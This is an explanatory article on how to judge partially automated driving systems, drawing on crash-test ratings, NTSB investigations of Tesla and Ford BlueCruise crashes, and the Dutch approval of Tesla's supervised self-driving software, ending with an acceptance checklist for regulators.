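Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, began grading assisted driving in 2020. It scored how well a car drove and how well it kept the driver engaged, took the lower of the two scores, and added a score for how the car coped in an emergency. A Tesla Model 3 graded that year had capable automation but received the second-lowest of four grades because it did too little to keep the driver engaged.

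The American institute IIHS rates the safeguards in partially automated cars, not how well the automation drives. A car does well if it monitors both the driver's gaze and hands, escalates its alerts quickly, and requires the driver to start or confirm lane changes. The automation should also be unavailable when the seat belt is undone or automatic emergency braking is off. In its first ratings, published in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor and none good.

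The European method is better for comparing whole systems because it doesn't let excellent automation make up for neglect of the driver. The American method is more useful for designing safeguards. Both programmes assess features that ought to lower the miss rate, m, but neither measures how many ordinary drivers miss a surprise failure, so a good grade is only indirect evidence of a low miss rate.

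### What crash investigations can establish

A crash investigation can show how a system's error combined with a driver's failure to catch it. The NTSB's unusually detailed final report on a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 describes how a Tesla Model X using Autopilot steered out of its lane towards the end of a concrete barrier. The car was no longer following another vehicle, and it sped up. It gave no collision warning and did not brake. It had detected no hands on the wheel for six seconds and had last reminded the driver to hold the wheel more than 15 minutes earlier. The driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone, neither braked nor steered.

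The car made a steering error, did not detect it, and was not due to give an attention alert when one was needed. An alert based on how long the driver's hands have been off the wheel will coincide with an error only by chance.

In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed and killed three people. The NTSB (2026) concluded that over-reliance contributed to both crashes. Shepardson reported for Reuters that neither driver tried to brake.

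In San Antonio, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, another driver had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda. At least one person therefore saw it in time. The Ford driver was probably distracted by the navigation system, according to a CNN story published by KVIA.

In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB determined that the driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to the driver over-relying on the automation and misusing it. The driver was also travelling about 27 mph (43 km/h) over the limit through roadworks. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* quotes the NTSB's finding that Ford's poor integration of its speed management with BlueCruise allowed the speeding.

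Ford points out that the NTSB found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a system can fail to brake for a stopped vehicle without malfunctioning. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that, according to the NTSB, even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented these crashes.

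Some drivers will be drunk, and although they are dangerous in any car, an assessor should ask whether the automation prevents their crashes or makes it easier for them to set off. We can't determine that from two crashes, or how often BlueCruise drivers braked successfully for stationary vehicles, which we would need to know to estimate m.

The NTSB determined the probable causes at a meeting on 31 March 2026. It recommended federal performance standards, crash data recording, better detection of distraction, and changes to BlueCruise to limit speeding. NHTSA had three open investigations of BlueCruise at the time and said it would review the recommendations.

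### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This Level 2 system can change lanes, turn at junctions and cross roundabouts. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take hold of it immediately. Sensors monitor drivers' eyes and check whether their hands are free to take the wheel. The car warns inattentive drivers and temporarily disables the system if they remain inattentive.

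The strongest argument for the approval is that RDW did its own testing. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June after a parliamentary debate, describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe. Its specialists checked how Tesla collected its data and reviewed Tesla's statistics. After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, and it can impose measures if the reports show a problem.

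RDW said in April that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In June it said the system was "at least as safe as" the others. The second claim is easier to defend, but RDW published no figures that would let outsiders check either one. It says commercial confidentiality limits what it can release.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". If the record is complete, we can be 95 per cent confident that such incidents happen less than once per 8 million km. However, the statement doesn't define a relevant incident, and 24 million km is too little to assess the risk of death. If manual drivers have one fatal crash per 200 million km, a system five times as dangerous would still have a 55 per cent chance of covering 24 million km without one.

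The distance also averages only 600 km per car. Most of these drivers had used the system for two months at most, whereas Strayer and colleagues found that attention declined on simpler highways over six to eight weeks. By late November, RDW had still not needed to intervene over a relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). That is somewhat more reassuring, because by then many drivers had used the system long enough to become complacent.

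### Tesla's own evidence

Tesla compared North American cars using the system with Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features on. The rate of major collisions was 40 to 69 per cent lower with the system, depending on the class of road. Because both groups drove Teslas with safety features, differences between old and new cars matter less than they would in a comparison with the average American car.

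Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. As an invented example, suppose automated and manual driving both lead to one collision per million km in dry weather and four in rain. If 95 per cent of automated driving and 70 per cent of manual driving is in dry weather, the overall rates are 1.15 collisions per million km for automated driving and 1.9 for manual. Automation would seem to reduce collisions by 39 per cent, even though it is no safer than manual driving in either kind of weather.

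Tesla's European tests avoid some of these problems. Its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles (about 1.3 million km) in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system's performance. But the tests provide little information about m, because test drivers know that their job is to find errors and will probably catch many that a commuter would miss.

We learn more about λ from the tests on fixed routes. Tesla reports more than 230,000 tests of particular situations in six European cities, with no safety-critical events. The pass rate at roundabouts was 98.9 per cent in 6,974 tests, which implies about 77 failures. Tesla classes none of these as safety-critical, but an assessor should examine them to see how close the car came to needing rescue.

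Tesla also argues that drivers stay attentive when the car changes lanes by itself. The driver monitor had issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5 per cent of 513 million North American lane changes, but that is still nearly 13 million. The figure includes only inattention that the monitor detected, so a less sensitive monitor would make drivers look more attentive. In European engineering cars, over 90 per cent of drivers made at least one relevant check before crossing the line. However, Tesla counted a look at the car's screen as a check, and the screen can't show a vehicle that the car has missed.

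### The case against approval

ETSC challenged the approval six days after RDW granted it. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks for evidence of benefits beyond those of the automatic braking and lane-keeping systems already mandatory in Europe. It cites 2024 IIHS research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. That research justifies the request, but it examined earlier systems from other manufacturers, so it does not show that Tesla's system has no benefit.

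ETSC also asked how RDW had assessed over-reliance after days, weeks and months of use, and whether the monitor can detect that a driver is holding a phone. Both questions concern m. In its June explanation, RDW describes extensive testing of the car but does not report how often ordinary drivers failed to correct it.

Another objection is that NHTSA is investigating whether the US version of the software runs red lights, and whether it fails to warn drivers when glare or something else impairs its cameras. The second problem would be a silent failure. RDW replies that the American and European versions are not comparable. This weakens the objection, but it equally weakens Tesla's use of North American collision rates to support European approval.

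In June, researchers also accused Tesla of exaggerating its safety record by comparing its cars with the average American car, which is older and has less safety technology (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, saying it had compared test cars using the system in Europe with recent Teslas that lacked the system and met European rules. This answers the complaint about old cars, but the comparison would still favour the system if professionals drove the test cars and owners drove the others.

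RDW has since approved stricter conditions. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) describes the first changes, announced on 3 November. Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, and the driver can now let it exceed the speed limit by at most 10 per cent, down from 50. On a motorway with a 130 km/h limit, that lowers the maximum from 195 to 143 km/h. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 245 metres to stop from the higher speed and 131 from the lower one, so drivers who notice a problem late have a considerably better chance of correcting it.

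Later that month RDW approved earlier attention warnings and a requirement to hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* adds that distraction during a manoeuvre will count as a full violation. This penalises inattention during a lane change, but too late to prevent the first dangerous lane change.

Eleven other EU countries have accepted the Dutch approval, most recently Italy on 19 November. A committee of member states will discuss EU-wide approval on 15 December. Tesla Mag's *Avec possibilité de vote* (2026) reports that the agenda allows for a vote. To pass, the proposal would need the support of at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population. The 12 countries that already allow the system have 28.6 per cent. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that, according to the European Commission, everyone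 involved still thinks technical changes are needed to resolve safety concerns. If the committee rejects the proposal, the national approvals will lapse after six months.

The published evidence makes a very high rate of serious incidents in the Netherlands unlikely. It does not establish that the system is safer than other driver assistance, or that drivers will still catch its errors after a year. Monthly reporting and the power to impose measures are sensible, but they will reveal whether drivers are missing a growing share of errors only if Tesla also reports the errors that drivers corrected and how late they corrected them.

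### An acceptance checklist

A regulator, test body or manufacturer could use the following checklist before approving a Level 2 system and after each major software change.

| What has to be true | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Critical errors are rare enough | Independently audited count per million km, by type of error and road, including errors that drivers corrected |
| Ordinary drivers catch silent errors | First-failure tests with owners after weeks of use; 299 drivers without a miss would support a miss rate below 1% |
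| Messages help drivers judge the car | Randomised comparison of displays, with events in which the car is right and events in which it is wrong |
| The monitor detects inattention | Alerts checked against video of real drives, including darkness, sunglasses and a phone in the hand |
| Inattentive drivers don't get automatic manoeuvres | Logs showing that the car starts no optional manoeuvre during an attention warning |
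| Attention lasts | Recordings of the same drivers over several months, compared with their own manual driving |
| Crashes do not increase | Comparison with similar cars and drivers on the same roads, in the same weather and at the same times of day |
| Somebody will notice if this changes | Mandatory crash data recording, automatic notification, and an authority that can restrict or withdraw the system |
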